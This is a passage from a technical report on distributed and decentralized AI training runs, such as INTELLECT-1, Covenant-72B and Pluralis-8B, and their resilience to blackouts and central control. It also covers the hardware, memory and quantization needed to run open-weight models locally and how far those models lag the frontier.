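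Finding the electricity would be harder than connecting the sites. Epoch AI doubts that these plants would be available and uses them to indicate how much capacity exists nearby. The grid also needs its peak-time plants when demand is highest. Epoch AI cites a study by Norris and colleagues, which found that the existing grid could supply 76 gigawatts of new data centers if they reduced their consumption for about 22 hours a year. A training run using this spare power would have to cope with sites, perhaps several at once, slowing down on the hottest or coldest days.

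If one site lost power completely, data could no longer pass through it, but the other 22 could still reach one another the other way around the ring, provided the software could reorganize the exchange. If two sites that aren't neighbors failed, the ring would split into separate parts. The fiber also needs electricity for its amplifiers, and the route would have about 60 of them if they were placed every 80 kilometers, as in Reddy's simulation. Epoch AI designed the network to find enough power and did not model how it would perform in a blackout.

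### Why single sites will probably grow first

The design seems feasible, but Epoch AI expects companies to prefer large campuses for as long as they can get the electricity, because linked sites need more permits and more complicated engineering. Every site also needs skilled workers and materials.

A single campus also lets a company use more training methods. Any method that works across distant sites will work on one campus, but the reverse isn't true. If researchers discovered a better method that required much more communication, a company with scattered sites might not be able to use it.

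Developers increasingly use their chips for generating artificial training text and for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training rewards the successful attempts. Different sites can generate text or make attempts separately, so Epoch AI considers this work easier to spread out than the initial training on text. It limited the 10-gigawatt design to initial training to test the hardest case.

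Utilities may also favor several smaller sites. A utility that builds power lines for one very large customer takes a large loss if demand for AI falls or the customer goes bankrupt. It can find new customers for a few hundred megawatts more easily than for several gigawatts. Even the highest-capacity US transmission corridors, with two 765-kilovolt circuits, carry only 6 to 7 gigawatts over long distances, so a 10-gigawatt campus would need more than one. Companies can generate their own electricity, but Epoch AI knew of no AI data center with plans for more than one gigawatt of off-grid power.

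Epoch AI predicted that companies would build single sites of up to about a gigawatt and use distributed clusters for anything over 10 gigawatts, with each site supplying between a few hundred megawatts and a few gigawatts. Construction since then fits the first part of the forecast, and the largest campuses have already passed one gigawatt. The developer Crusoe has said its planned 1.8-gigawatt data center in Wyoming could grow to 10 gigawatts, which would postpone the need to link distant sites. Microsoft's Wisconsin site is on course to become one of the largest in the world and is also part of a network. Linking sites therefore doesn't necessarily make each one smaller, and a power cut at one could still remove a large share of the computing power.

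The companies' reasons for spreading out suggest that their training runs may have little protection from blackouts. OpenAI needed more chips than one cluster had, Meta needs more electricity than one location can supply, and WhiteFiber's product is for customers who have run out of room. Of these developers' representatives, only Kurian gives power failures as a reason. A company that wants more capacity will build wherever it can get electricity soonest, and two such places may well be on the same grid. To protect a run from blackouts, it would have to choose sites on different grids, keep a full copy of the model at each, and have a controlling program at more than one site, none of which is necessary just to add capacity.

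## Public training runs over the internet

Since 2024, several small companies have trained language models on machines that belong to many owners and exchange data over the internet. Outsiders supplied at least part of the computing power, and some companies have published detailed records of who took part and how often machines dropped out. Each run happened once, with its own software, training text and participants, so differences between the resulting models can have many causes.

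The table covers the three runs with the fullest records. The FLOP figure for Covenant-72B comes from the common rule of thumb of six operations per weight per training token.

| | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Late 2024 | Report in March 2026 | May 14 to June 23, 2026 |
| Weights | 10 billion | 72 billion | 8.6 billion |
| Tokens | 1 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 500 billion |
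| FLOP | 6 × 10^22 | 4.8 × 10^23 | 3.1 × 10^22 |
| Nodes at one time | Up to 14 | 17 on average, at most 20 contributing | 44 run by the company, about 60 by outsiders |
| Hardware per node | 8 H100s | At least 8 B200s | One graphics card with at least 24 GB of memory |
| Duration | About 6 weeks | About 80 days (calculated) | 40 days |
| Who could join | Approved participants | Anyone with the hardware, subject to scoring | Anyone who passed the tests, for the middle layers only |

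### Runs with approved participants

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 with DiLoCo, synchronizing the nodes every 100 inner steps and sending updates in 8 bits per number. According to Epoch AI, the nodes worked alone for about 38 minutes and then spent 7 minutes exchanging results. Each node held a complete copy of the model, so losing one of 14 would have removed about 7 percent of the computing power but no part of the model.

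Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1 was about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a model from the same period trained with a similar amount of computing. That suggests Prime Intellect did not waste most of its computing by training over the internet, although the two models differ a lot in size and training text.

Consilience 40B, a 2025 project of Nous Research, had four times as many weights as INTELLECT-1 and used 1.2 trillion tokens, so its training took almost five times as much arithmetic. Yet when Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) tested both models in *Covenant-72B*, Consilience scored lower on all seven tests. On MMLU, a four-choice test of general knowledge, it got 24.2 percent right, no better than guessing, while INTELLECT-1 got 32.7 percent. Lidin and colleagues were developing a rival model, and they tested a checkpoint from the first run of a project they describe as ongoing.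 The low scores may therefore have little to do with distributed training.

### Scattered machines for reinforcement learning

For INTELLECT-2, in 2025, Prime Intellect started with QwQ-32B, a finished open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and improved it through reinforcement learning. More than 800 nodes took part. The method works in a loop:

1. The training nodes send out the current weights.
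2. Scattered nodes use them to write several answers to each of many problems.
3. A program scores the answers and compares those written for the same problem.
4. The training nodes adjust the weights to make the better answers more likely, and the loop repeats.

The scattered nodes can keep generating output while an update is in transit, using weights that are usually two to five steps old. This makes slow connections much less of a problem than in the initial training on text.

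Suppose the nodes write eight answers to a math problem and three are correct. Training makes those three more likely. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from comparing them, so INTELLECT-2 discards the group. The nodes therefore had to write more answers, and they did four times as much computing as the training nodes.

The scattered nodes that generate answers don't depend on one another, so if a blackout removed 100 of 800 equal nodes, the supply of answers would fall by an eighth. A blackout at the training nodes would stop the learning, even though those nodes did only a fifth of the computing. The nodes that generate answers would still have a working version of the model.

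INTELLECT-2 also depended on training that Alibaba had already done. Prime Intellect later did a larger run of the same kind, INTELLECT-3, on centralized hardware, so despite its name, it is not evidence of further progress in distributed training.

### Covenant-72B

Covenant-72B is the largest of these public runs, both in number of weights and in the amount of computation used to train it. Covenant AI trained it with SparseLoCo, the method that sends only the largest changes, and let anyone with suitable hardware take part without approval. The Bittensor blockchain, a public ledger that many computers keep jointly, recorded the participants and paid them in its own currency.

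In each round, every node trained its replica for 30 inner steps within a fixed 20-minute window. It then selected one in 64 of its changes and uploaded them to online storage. A validator, a program that checks the nodes' work, chose up to 20 updates. All the nodes downloaded and merged these before starting the next round.

When anyone can join, a node could send random numbers or copy another node's update and collect the payment. Covenant AI addressed this with a scoring system called Gauntlet. The validator measures the model's loss on a small sample of text, applies one node's update, and measures the loss again. An update that lowers the loss gets a better score. To save computing, the validator does this for only some nodes in each round and keeps a running ranking of all of them. Quicker checks on every node show whether it is active and has the current weights.

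Gauntlet detects copying by giving each node its own share of the text. If a node trained on its assigned text, its update should lower the loss more on that text than on other text, for example by 0.010 compared with 0.005. If the figures are reversed, the node probably trained on something else or copied its update, and Gauntlet gives it a negative score. The system also scales each update relative to the median size, so one enormous update cannot overwhelm the average.

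On average, 24.4 nodes submitted updates and 16.9 contributed to the model. With this surplus, another node could often replace one that left, though the validator had rejected some of the spare nodes for poor work. At least 70 registered identities contributed over the whole run. Participation was still lower than planned for a time, and after about 80,000 inner steps the engineers extended the training schedule to reach the intended amount of text.

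Lidin and colleagues report that each exchange took 70 seconds, so the nodes spent 94.5 percent of their time computing. They calculate 82.1 percent for INTELLECT-1, a much smaller model. Training on 1.1 trillion tokens at Covenant-72B's settings would take about 5,500 rounds, or roughly 80 days without interruptions.

The reported connection speeds are hard to reconcile with the 70 seconds. Lidin and colleagues give limits of 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. At 14 bits for each number sent, one update is about 2 gigabytes. Uploading it would take 143 seconds at the stated speed, and downloading the other 19 updates would take ten minutes. If the limits were actually in megabytes per second, eight times as fast, the transfers would take about a minute and a half, much closer to the reported time. The nodes probably needed download speeds of several gigabits per second.

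### Scores against centrally trained models

Lidin and colleagues compared the model with two others trained in ordinary data centers. K2, from the open research project LLM360, has 65 billion weights, and Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, from 2023, has 70 billion. Averaged over the seven tests, Covenant-72B scored 69.6 percent, K2 69.3 and LLaMA-2-70B 71.3. Covenant-72B was slightly ahead of both on MMLU, with 67.1 percent against K2's 65.5 and LLaMA-2-70B's 65.6. It was behind both on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending for a short passage, with 80.6 percent against 82.9 and 84.3.

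It reached these scores with about 13 percent less arithmetic than K2 and 43 percent less than LLaMA-2-70B. Better training text may explain much of the saving, because developers had learned a good deal about selecting text since 2023. Covenant AI used a newer collection of web pages and finished training on 14 billion tokens of higher-quality material, including instructions, mathematics and code. The better text could hide a considerable penalty from infrequent synchronization. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparisons are not fully controlled, so the scores can't be used to measure that penalty.

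The company then trained a chat version offline on another 14.8 billion tokens. It followed instructions better than the chat versions of K2 and LLaMA-2-70B. However, it scored 63.9 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while K2 scored 79.0. In *ImportAI 449*, Clark describes Covenant-72B as a standard model that people would have enjoyed using in 2023 or 2024.

### Homes or rented machines

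The nodes behind Covenant-72B were almost certainly not home computers. In *Rent B200 GPUs by the Hour*, the cloud marketplace Lium describes the B200 as a data center chip and rents it from $5.05 an hour. At that price, renting eight for 80 days would cost about $78,000. Nvidia's server with eight B200s can draw around 14 kilowatts, more than ten times the average consumption of a US home. The connection speeds calculated above would also be unusual in a house.

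At four bytes per number, the weights, the gradients and AdamW's two records for every weight take up about 1.15 terabytes. Eight B200s have 1.44 terabytes of memory, and the unsent changes would fill the rest. The software therefore moved the unsent changes out of the chips' memory during training and back in for the exchange.

This evidence is indirect, because Lidin and colleagues do not say where the nodes were or who owned them. If 17 equal nodes were at 17 different sites, each would have about 6 percent of the computing power. But participants who rent machines separately can easily end up in the same data center, and one owner could register several nodes. One power cut could then remove much more than 6 percent of the computing power, and the scoring system would not reveal this.

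### How Pluralis-8B divided the model

Pluralis Research designed its run for machines too small to hold a whole replica of the model. Training a model with 8.6 billion weights takes about 140 gigabytes of memory when four numbers are stored per weight, and the smallest graphics cards in the run had 24 gigabytes. The company's software, Agora, therefore gives each node one pipeline stage, much as SWARM does.

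*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a model split into seven stages. The head, which converts text into numbers, has six layers, the five body stages have four each, and the tail, which calculates the model's predictions, has six. Many nodes hold copies of the same stage. Trainers, which need no graphics card, route each piece of text through these nodes, as in SWARM.

The trainer sends the corrections back through the same nodes, because copies of a stage differ slightly. In a test on a model with a billion weights, sending the corrections back through different copies left the loss about 0.4 higher after 8,000 steps.

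Ordinary pipeline traffic would have been far too heavy for home connections. Each token passes between stages as a list of 5,120 numbers, so a 4,096-token passage amounts to 671 megabits. Sending it at 200 megabits per second takes more than three seconds, while a body stage computes for only about 0.3 seconds.

Pluralis reduced this traffic a hundredfold by restricting what the stages can produce. A point in a room has three coordinates, but if everyone knows that all the points lie on one particular sheet of paper, two are enough. In the same way, Pluralis-8B's stages can change a token's list of numbers in only about 51 directions out of 5,120. Write X for the full table of numbers, K for the part that both nodes already know, and U for the table that defines the 51 directions. The sender and the receiver then calculate:

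sent = (X − K) × U

restored X = sent × Uᵀ + K

Here Uᵀ is U with its rows and columns exchanged. The receiver recovers X with no compression error, because the weights cannot produce anything outside the permitted directions. The restriction does reduce the number of trainable weights, from about 12 billion to 8.6 billion for the same design.

Nodes holding the same stage also have to keep their weights similar. Each node takes its own training steps, and every 20 steps the nodes average 5 percent of their weights, a different 5 percent each time. A step took about 50 seconds, so averaging all the weights once took over five hours. Nodes continue training during the averaging. If a node submits a weight of 0.50 and has changed it to 0.49 by the time the average comes back as 0.47, it subtracts 0.03, the difference between the submitted weight and the average, from 0.49 and gets 0.46. This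 preserves the progress the node made while waiting.

### Who contributed to Pluralis-8B

Contributors needed a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, 80 gigabytes of system memory, a download speed of 200 megabits per second and a latency of at most 80 milliseconds. Pluralis accepted consumer and workstation cards and one data center model, the L40S. Its software also checked whether other nodes could reach a contributor's machine and whether its owner had altered the program.

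A newly admitted node went through a probation period. It normally started from an outdated checkpoint, so for the first 400 steps it only received averaged weights. For the next 100 steps, it processed text without influencing the average. A node that failed two out of three rounds of averaging had to leave. Probation took about seven hours, so spare machines could not immediately replace those lost in a blackout.

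Pluralis limited outside contributors to 60 at a time. People applied from 612 internet addresses, 404 of which were never admitted. Admitted applicants waited a median of 5.8 hours. Pluralis set the limit partly because copies of a stage are harder to keep in agreement as their number grows, a problem much like the replica penalty in DiLoCo.

Over the 40 days, 176 operators supplied 330 nodes. Avraham and colleagues call the hardware predominantly consumer graphics cards, and two gaming cards, the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090, made up 55 percent of the nodes. But the median node had 504 gigabytes of system memory, around ten times what a well-equipped gaming computer has. The L40S made up 22 percent of the nodes overall, and by the end it was the most common card, at 35 percent of the active machines. Many contributors were probably using servers, perhaps rented ones, and some of the gaming cards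 may have been in servers too.

Pluralis also provided much of the computing power. It ran all 8 head nodes, all 16 tail nodes and 4 nodes in each body stage. The head and tail nodes accounted for 30 percent of the combined peak speed, and their average speed per node matches that of the RTX PRO 6000, a professional card. If Pluralis used the same card in the body stages, its share at any given time was about 56 percent, even though 330 outside nodes took part in the public run.

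A signal can travel at most 8,000 kilometers each way through fiber within the 80-millisecond latency limit, which gives a rough idea of how far apart the machines could be. The median latency was 28 milliseconds, which allows at most 2,800 kilometers, so many of the machines could have been on the same continent and possibly on the same electrical grid.

### Efficiency and departures

Avraham and colleagues found that the run processed 63 percent as many tokens per unit of theoretical computing power as the training of a similar model on a cluster of H100s. Chips in the body stages were busy less than half the time, partly because Pluralis kept spare chips there so that departures wouldn't hold up the other stages. Contributors with faster connections did no more work than those near the minimum speed, but the most distant contributors completed about 40 percent fewer batches than the nearest.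 The distant contributors also tended to have slower cards, so distance explains only part of that gap.

The 63 percent figure measures speed, not model quality. To test quality, the researchers trained a reference model on a dedicated cluster, and it reached a slightly lower loss than Pluralis-8B. The reference model used the same compression and averaging, though, so the comparison measures only the effect of unreliable machines. The comparison also lasted only 27,000 steps, while the public run lasted 60,000.

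Nodes joined 669 times and left 607 times, and the run kept about 60 outside contributors throughout. Individual departures had little effect. Around step 40,000, many contributors disappeared at once. The loss rose briefly and returned to its earlier course within a few thousand steps, or a day or more at 50 seconds per step. Avraham and colleagues don't identify the cause but mention an outage at a computing provider as one possibility. This event was the closest any of these runs came to a documented blackout, but Pluralis's own nodes were still working in every stage.

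Tests on the billion-weight model help explain why the run recovered. The researchers cut the number of nodes in each body stage from 16 to 8, and the loss stayed close to that of a run in which no nodes left. They then added machines with very different connections, so the fastest processed about ten times as much text as the slowest. Learning slowed for a while when long delays disrupted the averaging, and recovered after 7 of 36 struggling nodes shut themselves down.

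Machines that stayed connected but kept failing to exchange weights did more harm. While fewer than about 85 percent of nodes were completing each round of averaging, the model learned noticeably more slowly. It recovered after the researchers removed the faulty machines. A node that loses power soon drops off the list of participants, so a clean power cut could be easier to handle in this respect than a bad connection. The 85 percent figure is only a rough guide because it comes from one run on a small model.

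### Services that remained central

Prime Intellect and Nous Research decided who could join INTELLECT-1 and Consilience 40B, but that does not by itself mean that a blackout at their offices would have stopped nodes already training. In INTELLECT-2, a failure of the training nodes would have stopped progress within a few steps.

Covenant-72B kept its training text and the nodes' updates in online storage. The nodes exchanged updates through storage run by Cloudflare, a large internet company, instead of connecting to one another directly. Cloudflare runs many data centers, so one local blackout would probably not have cut off access, but the company or someone with legal power over it could have. If the validator had stopped with no replacement, nodes could have finished their inner steps but could not have determined which updates to merge. Engineers at Covenant AI also changed the training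 settings when participation fell and again when progress slowed.

A dispute over the ledger began soon after the run. In April 2026, Covenant AI left Bittensor and accused its co-founder, Jacob Steeves, of controlling the network despite its promise of decentralization, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Covenant AI alleged, among other things, that he had suspended payments to its part of the network. The Block reported the next day that Steeves denied having the power to do so. Whether or not he has that power, participants paid by the hour for rented machines, and many would presumably leave if the payments stopped. Stopping the payments could therefore end such a run without cutting its electricity.

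Pluralis-8B was the most dependent on its organizer. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that "this run was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes." Only the company's machines held the model's head and tail, and only they calculated the averages within each stage. These machines were in a data center, or possibly several. If all of them were at one site, a blackout there would have stopped training, however many contributors still had power.

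The run could have resumed from a checkpoint, which Pluralis saved to cloud storage every 500 steps, or about every seven hours. Its engineers would have had to load the weights onto new machines and restart the head and tail. Until then, contributors would have had pieces of the middle of the model and no way to produce text with them.

Agora's designers want to prevent any one party from obtaining the full weights. In this run, however, Pluralis had nodes in all seven stages and saved their weights. Contributors were confined to the body stages, so splitting the model did keep them from obtaining all of it. A network split this way is easier to stop than one whose members each hold a complete copy.

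A single program, the Authorizer, admitted nodes and assigned them to stages. It issued temporary credentials, which nodes could verify among themselves without contacting it again. Training could therefore continue if the Authorizer failed briefly, but nodes would eventually have lost access as their credentials expired. Pluralis's program for monitoring the network's health was less important, and was offline for up to two days in May, apparently without stopping the run.

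### Size compared with frontier models

Training INTELLECT-1 took about 1/600 as much computation as training Llama 3.1, which Meta had released a few months earlier. Covenant-72B took about 1/1,000 of the computation Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, a 2025 model, and Pluralis-8B took about 1/16,000. Clark compares Covenant-72B's roughly 160 chips with the tens to hundreds of thousands used for a frontier model.

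Epoch AI credited Covenant AI's network with 9 × 10^17 operations per second in December 2025, but that figure looks too high for the training run. Twenty nodes working at the published settings would perform fewer than 10^17 operations per second. At that speed, the network would have needed more than a century to match the computation used to train Grok 4.

When Covenant-72B's report appeared in March 2026, the model scored roughly level with one that Meta had released 32 months earlier. Avraham and colleagues judge their model by its training loss and did not aim to make it competitive. They set the learning schedule for 154,900 steps, enough to cover their full 1.3-trillion-token text collection, but ended the run after 60,000.

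No public run over the internet appears to have surpassed Covenant-72B between July and early December 2026. Core Automation's run across 9,000 miles used two clusters and a model with fewer than half as many weights. The much larger Marin 535B is public in a different sense, because anyone can follow its code, experiments and results during training. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) calls it the largest open and live training run in history.

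Unlike runs spread among volunteers, Marin uses 11 of Nvidia's NVL72 racks, with 792 chips in total, according to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife Lori donated the computing time through their foundation. The planned run would use about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP over three months, more than five times as much as Covenant-72B. Eleven racks fit in one room, and if Marin's are all in one place, a single power cut could interrupt the entire run.

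## Measurements of capable models running at a single small site

Covenant-72B needed a validator to choose which updates to merge, and Pluralis-8B needed its organizer's machines at both ends of the model. A finished model needs neither. Its weights no longer change, so copies at different sites stay identical, and a site with a complete copy can answer users without exchanging data with other sites. If 100 sites each run their own copy and one loses power, the other 99 keep running at their usual speed.

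### How much memory a model needs

A machine running a model normally keeps all the weights in memory. It also keeps intermediate results for every earlier token in the conversation, so that it doesn't have to calculate them again for each new one. Engineers call these stored results the KV cache. The total is:

memory in bytes = weights × bits per weight ÷ 8 + tokens in the conversation × bytes stored per token

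Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, stores 2,048 numbers per token in each of its 32 layers, or about 131 kilobytes per token at two bytes per number. A conversation of 1,000 tokens therefore takes up 0.13 gigabytes, and one of 128,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, takes up 17 gigabytes, slightly more than the model's weights at 16 bits each.

In short conversations, the weights take up nearly all the memory a model uses, so the table gives the memory for the weights alone in four open-weight models of late 2026. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, lists the model sizes in *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* and its Chinese-language counterpart for large models, *大型开放权重 AI 模型比较(>150B)*. The DGX Spark is a desktop AI computer from Nvidia with 128 gigabytes of memory.

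| Model | Weights | At 16 bits | At 4 bits | Hardware that can hold the 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2 Horizon 7B | 7 billion | 14 GB | 3.5 GB | A phone with 12 GB of memory |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 27 billion | 54 GB | 13.5 GB | One gaming graphics card with 24 GB |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 1,506 GB | 377 GB | Several linked DGX Sparks |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 1,400 GB | At least 11 linked DGX Sparks |

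Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score of the large open-weight models in November 2026. At 4 bits per weight, it is still too big for a desk-sized cluster of eight Sparks, the most Nvidia officially supports linking, but GLM-5.3 fits.

### Storing the weights in fewer bits

Quantization, which Streaming DiLoCo applies to updates during training, can also round a finished model's weights to fewer bits. In a simple version, software divides the weights into small blocks and stores each weight as a whole number to be multiplied by a step size. Suppose a block contains 0.70, −0.32, 0.08 and 0.21. Four bits can represent 16 values, such as the whole numbers from −8 to 7. With a step of 0.10, the software stores 7, −3, 1 and 2, which the chip later converts back to 0.70, −0.30, 0.10 and 0.20. Three of the four weights are now slightly wrong, but a layer adds up thousands of products of weights and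 inputs, and many of the errors cancel.

The step sizes take up space too, and developers often keep sensitive parts of a model at higher precision. Nvidia's 4-bit version of GLM-5.3 averages 5 bits per weight, so it takes up about 470 gigabytes instead of 377. Hobbyists compress models further. noze's *Local inference on DGX Spark* (2026) describes a version of the earlier GLM-5.2 that uses 4 bits for the most important weights and 2 bits for rarely used ones. Its 744 billion weights take up 272 gigabytes, which fits on three Sparks. Rounding this coarsely usually makes a model somewhat less accurate.

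Quantization also makes a model faster, because the chip has fewer bytes to read. In its *NVIDIA DGX Spark Cluster Review*, the hardware review site StorageReview tested Llama 3.1 8B on two linked Sparks with one request at a time. The 8-bit version ran 1.7 times as fast as the 16-bit version, and the 4-bit version 2.5 times as fast.

### Why mixture-of-experts models suit small machines

For a single user, writing speed depends mostly on how quickly the chip can read weights from memory, since it has to read every weight it uses once per token. That sets an approximate ceiling:

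highest speed = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights used per token

A Spark can read 273 gigabytes per second from memory. LMSYS (2025), which develops software for running models, tested the machine and found that this bandwidth is its main bottleneck. Qwen3.8 27B is a dense model, so the Spark must read all 13.5 gigabytes of the model's weights for every token. This limits it to at most 20 tokens per second, and Nvidia measured about 12.

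A mixture-of-experts model uses only a few of its experts for each token. Nemotron 3 Super has 120 billion weights but uses only 12 billion per token. At 4 bits per weight, those take up 6 gigabytes, which raises the maximum possible speed to about 45 tokens per second. A user reported 23 tokens per second in a post on Nvidia's forum, *Nemotron-3-Super-120B-A12B-NVFP4 on single DGX Spark*. The model is more than four times as large as Qwen3.8 27B but generated text almost twice as fast. Some of that speed came from the user's software, which let the model predict several tokens ahead.

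A mixture-of-experts model reads and computes with only some of its weights for each token. GLM-5.3 uses 40 billion of its 753 billion weights per token, and Kimi K3.1 Pro uses 104 billion of 2.8 trillion. The machine still has to keep all the weights in memory, because the next token may need any of the experts. These models therefore suit machines with a lot of fairly slow memory, such as the Spark and Apple's larger laptops, better than gaming cards, which have faster memory but much less of it.

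### Speed, power and price

Phones can run only the smallest models, but doing so uses little energy. According to *AgentStop* (2026), running Gemma 2B on an iPhone 14 Pro uses about 0.1 percent of the battery for every 100 tokens (60 to 80 words) written. At that rate, a full charge would last for roughly 100,000 tokens. That is plenty for answering questions, but a coding agent, a model that works through a programming task in many steps, can write tens of thousands of tokens on one task and often reads ten times as many.

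*AgentStop* also tracks the power use of an Apple M1 Max laptop running such an agent with a 30-billion-weight model. Power spiked whenever the model processed new text and settled at a lower, steadier level while it generated text.

Energy use varies widely between models even on the same graphics card. In *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs*, Zähl, Dalipaj and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion weights on an RTX 4060 Ti and sampled the card's power twice a second. A 7-billion-weight Mistral model used up to 8.6 times as much energy per token as the most efficient model. But one of the smallest models used an unusually large amount of energy per question because it wrote out long chains of reasoning before answering.

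The next table gives measured speeds for one user on larger hardware. The graphics card result comes from an anonymous blog, Intelligibberish's *Open-Weight LLM Showdown Week 7* (2026), so it deserves some caution. The results for two Sparks come from StorageReview, those for four from a forum post, *Qwen3.5-397B-A17B-int4-AutoRound*, and those for eight from Nvidia. The power figures are the manufacturers' ratings, which actual consumption seldom reaches, and the figure for the graphics card excludes the rest of the computer. The Sparks' power and price figures are multiples of the 240 watts and $3,999 that StorageReview gave for one unit at launch, and they exclude networking equipment.

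| Hardware | Model | Weights (used per token) | Tokens per second | Rated power | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One used RTX 3090 card | Qwen3.5 35B | 35 billion (3 billion) | 112 | 350 W | $800 |
| One DGX Spark | Nemotron 3 Super | 120 billion (12 billion) | 23 | 240 W | $4,000 |
| Two Sparks | GPT-OSS-120B | 120 billion (5 billion) | 40 | 480 W | $8,000 |
| Four Sparks | Qwen3.5 397B | 397 billion (17 billion) | 37 | 960 W | $16,000 |
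| Eight Sparks | GLM-5.3 | 753 billion (40 billion) | 31 | 1,920 W | $32,000 |

People read at about 6 tokens per second, so all of these are comfortable for one person. At full power, eight Sparks would slightly exceed the 1,800 watts of an ordinary US household circuit, and a small portable generator could supply them. The user with four Sparks reported a total of 134 watts, but that is probably a reading from the graphics chips, not the machines' draw from the wall.

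### Nvidia's eight-machine test and the independent results

In October 2026, Nvidia (2026) published results for GLM-5.3 running on eight Sparks linked by a network switch. In these tests, the model predicted three tokens ahead at each step and kept the correct predictions.

| Requests at once | Writing speed per user | Total writing speed | Reading speed per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 tokens/s | 31 tokens/s | 1,600 tokens/s |
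| 4 | 21 tokens/s | 51 tokens/s | 750 tokens/s |
| 8 | 18 tokens/s | 67 tokens/s | 473 tokens/s |

The columns seem inconsistent, since eight users at 18 tokens per second each would make 144, more than twice the stated total of 67. The total probably includes time when some requests were still waiting for the machines to read their prompts. If so, each user received about 8 tokens per second on average over the whole test.

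Nobody independent appears to have repeated this exact test. StorageReview tested pairs of Sparks and was skeptical of larger clusters, which it considers more a "learning lab" than a way to serve users. It cites results from other users in which speed per user could fall below 10 tokens per second for any model big enough to need the extra machines. Nvidia's total for eight simultaneous requests implies a similar speed per request.

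Nvidia's claim that eight Sparks can run GLM-5.3 at 31 tokens per second for one user is plausible, given the independent result from four Sparks. Qwen3.5 397B uses about 8.5 gigabytes of weights per token, and four Sparks can together read 1,092 gigabytes per second, so they can generate at most about 128 tokens per second. The measured speed was 37, or 29 percent of that limit. The same calculation for GLM-5.3 on eight Sparks, at 5 bits per weight, gives a limit of 87, and Nvidia's 31 is 36 percent of it. Guessing tokens ahead and newer communication software could explain why Nvidia's percentage is higher.

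Communication between the machines accounts for much of the lost speed. Nvidia splits each layer across all the Sparks with tensor parallelism, so they must exchange results twice per layer for every token. For an 80-layer model, StorageReview counts 160 exchanges per token, compared with one when each of two machines holds half the layers. On Qwen3.8 27B, eight Sparks generated text about 3 times as fast as one, or 4.4 times as fast when they used Nvidia's new communication software.

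StorageReview found that the faster way to split a model across two machines depends on how many requests they handle at once. With one request, GPT-OSS-120B on two Sparks generated 40 tokens per second under tensor parallelism and 29 under pipeline parallelism, which leaves one machine idle while the other works on that request. With 128 requests, pipeline parallelism generated 555 tokens per second and tensor parallelism 252, because each machine in the pipeline always had a request to process.

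### How far local models lag behind the frontier

A small site can't run the best closed models, such as Claude and GPT, because their developers don't release the weights. Researchers therefore measure how long it takes for a model that anyone can run to reach the same test scores.

In August 2025, Epoch AI measured how far models that fit on a single RTX 5090, a gaming card that then cost less than $2,500, lagged behind the leading models. It compared release dates and scores on four measures of capability and found a lag of 6 to 12 months. For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in December 2024, and Qwen3 30B-A3B, which fits on the card, scored 53 less than eight months later.

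That estimate is more than a year old, but newer scores are consistent with it. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) reported in April that Qwen3.5 27B had matched GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting, eight months after GPT-5 came out. In August, Qwen3.8 27B scored 52 on the version of the index then in use, one point behind GLM-5.2, a model 28 times its size (Willison, 2026). The highest score a month earlier was 60, for Claude Fable 5 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

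A site with more memory can get closer to the frontier. On Artificial Analysis's newer Progress Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 341, GLM-5.3 323 and Qwen3.8 27B 303. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, with 180 billion weights, scores 320 and takes up 90 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight. One $4,000 Spark can hold it, so a single computer could run a model nearly as good, by this measure, as the one Nvidia ran on eight. Gemma 4 31B, one of the strongest models of its size in April, scores 254.

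Epoch AI put the average lag of open-weight models of any size behind closed models at four months between January and May 2026, using an index that combines many benchmarks. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capabilities at 6 to 7 months in October. The UK's AI Security Institute had earlier estimated 4 to 7 months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

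Models that run on phones are much further behind. Tunguz, an investor, calculates that one such model, Gemma 4 E4B, matched GPT-4o after 23 months. The comparison uses only HumanEval, an old set of short programming exercises.

Benchmarks may make these lags look shorter than they are. Epoch AI warned that developers of small open models are more likely to optimize them for particular tests. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, counted the months between the first closed model and the first open one to reach each of a series of score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart. The lag was 4 to 6 months on benchmarks with public questions and 8 to 10 months on those with private questions, which developers can train on less easily. Its authors suspect the lag is longer still for real work.

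Some of the private tests could exaggerate the gap, though. OpenAI has access to most of the problems in one of them, FrontierMath, and the outside companies that host open models for testing sometimes run them badly. Comparing models directly on one's own work avoids both problems but is subjective. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) found that the open model Kimi K3 may score higher than Claude Fable 5 on their set of tests, but they still preferred Fable for daily work.

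Small models are particularly weak in factual knowledge. On AA-Omniscience, a test that rewards correct answers and penalizes wrong ones, Qwen3.5 27B scored −42 and GPT-5 scored −10, even though their overall scores were equal. The 397-billion-weight version of Qwen3.5 scored −30, which fits Artificial Analysis's explanation that models with more weights can store more facts. A small model can look facts up online, but only while it has a working internet connection.

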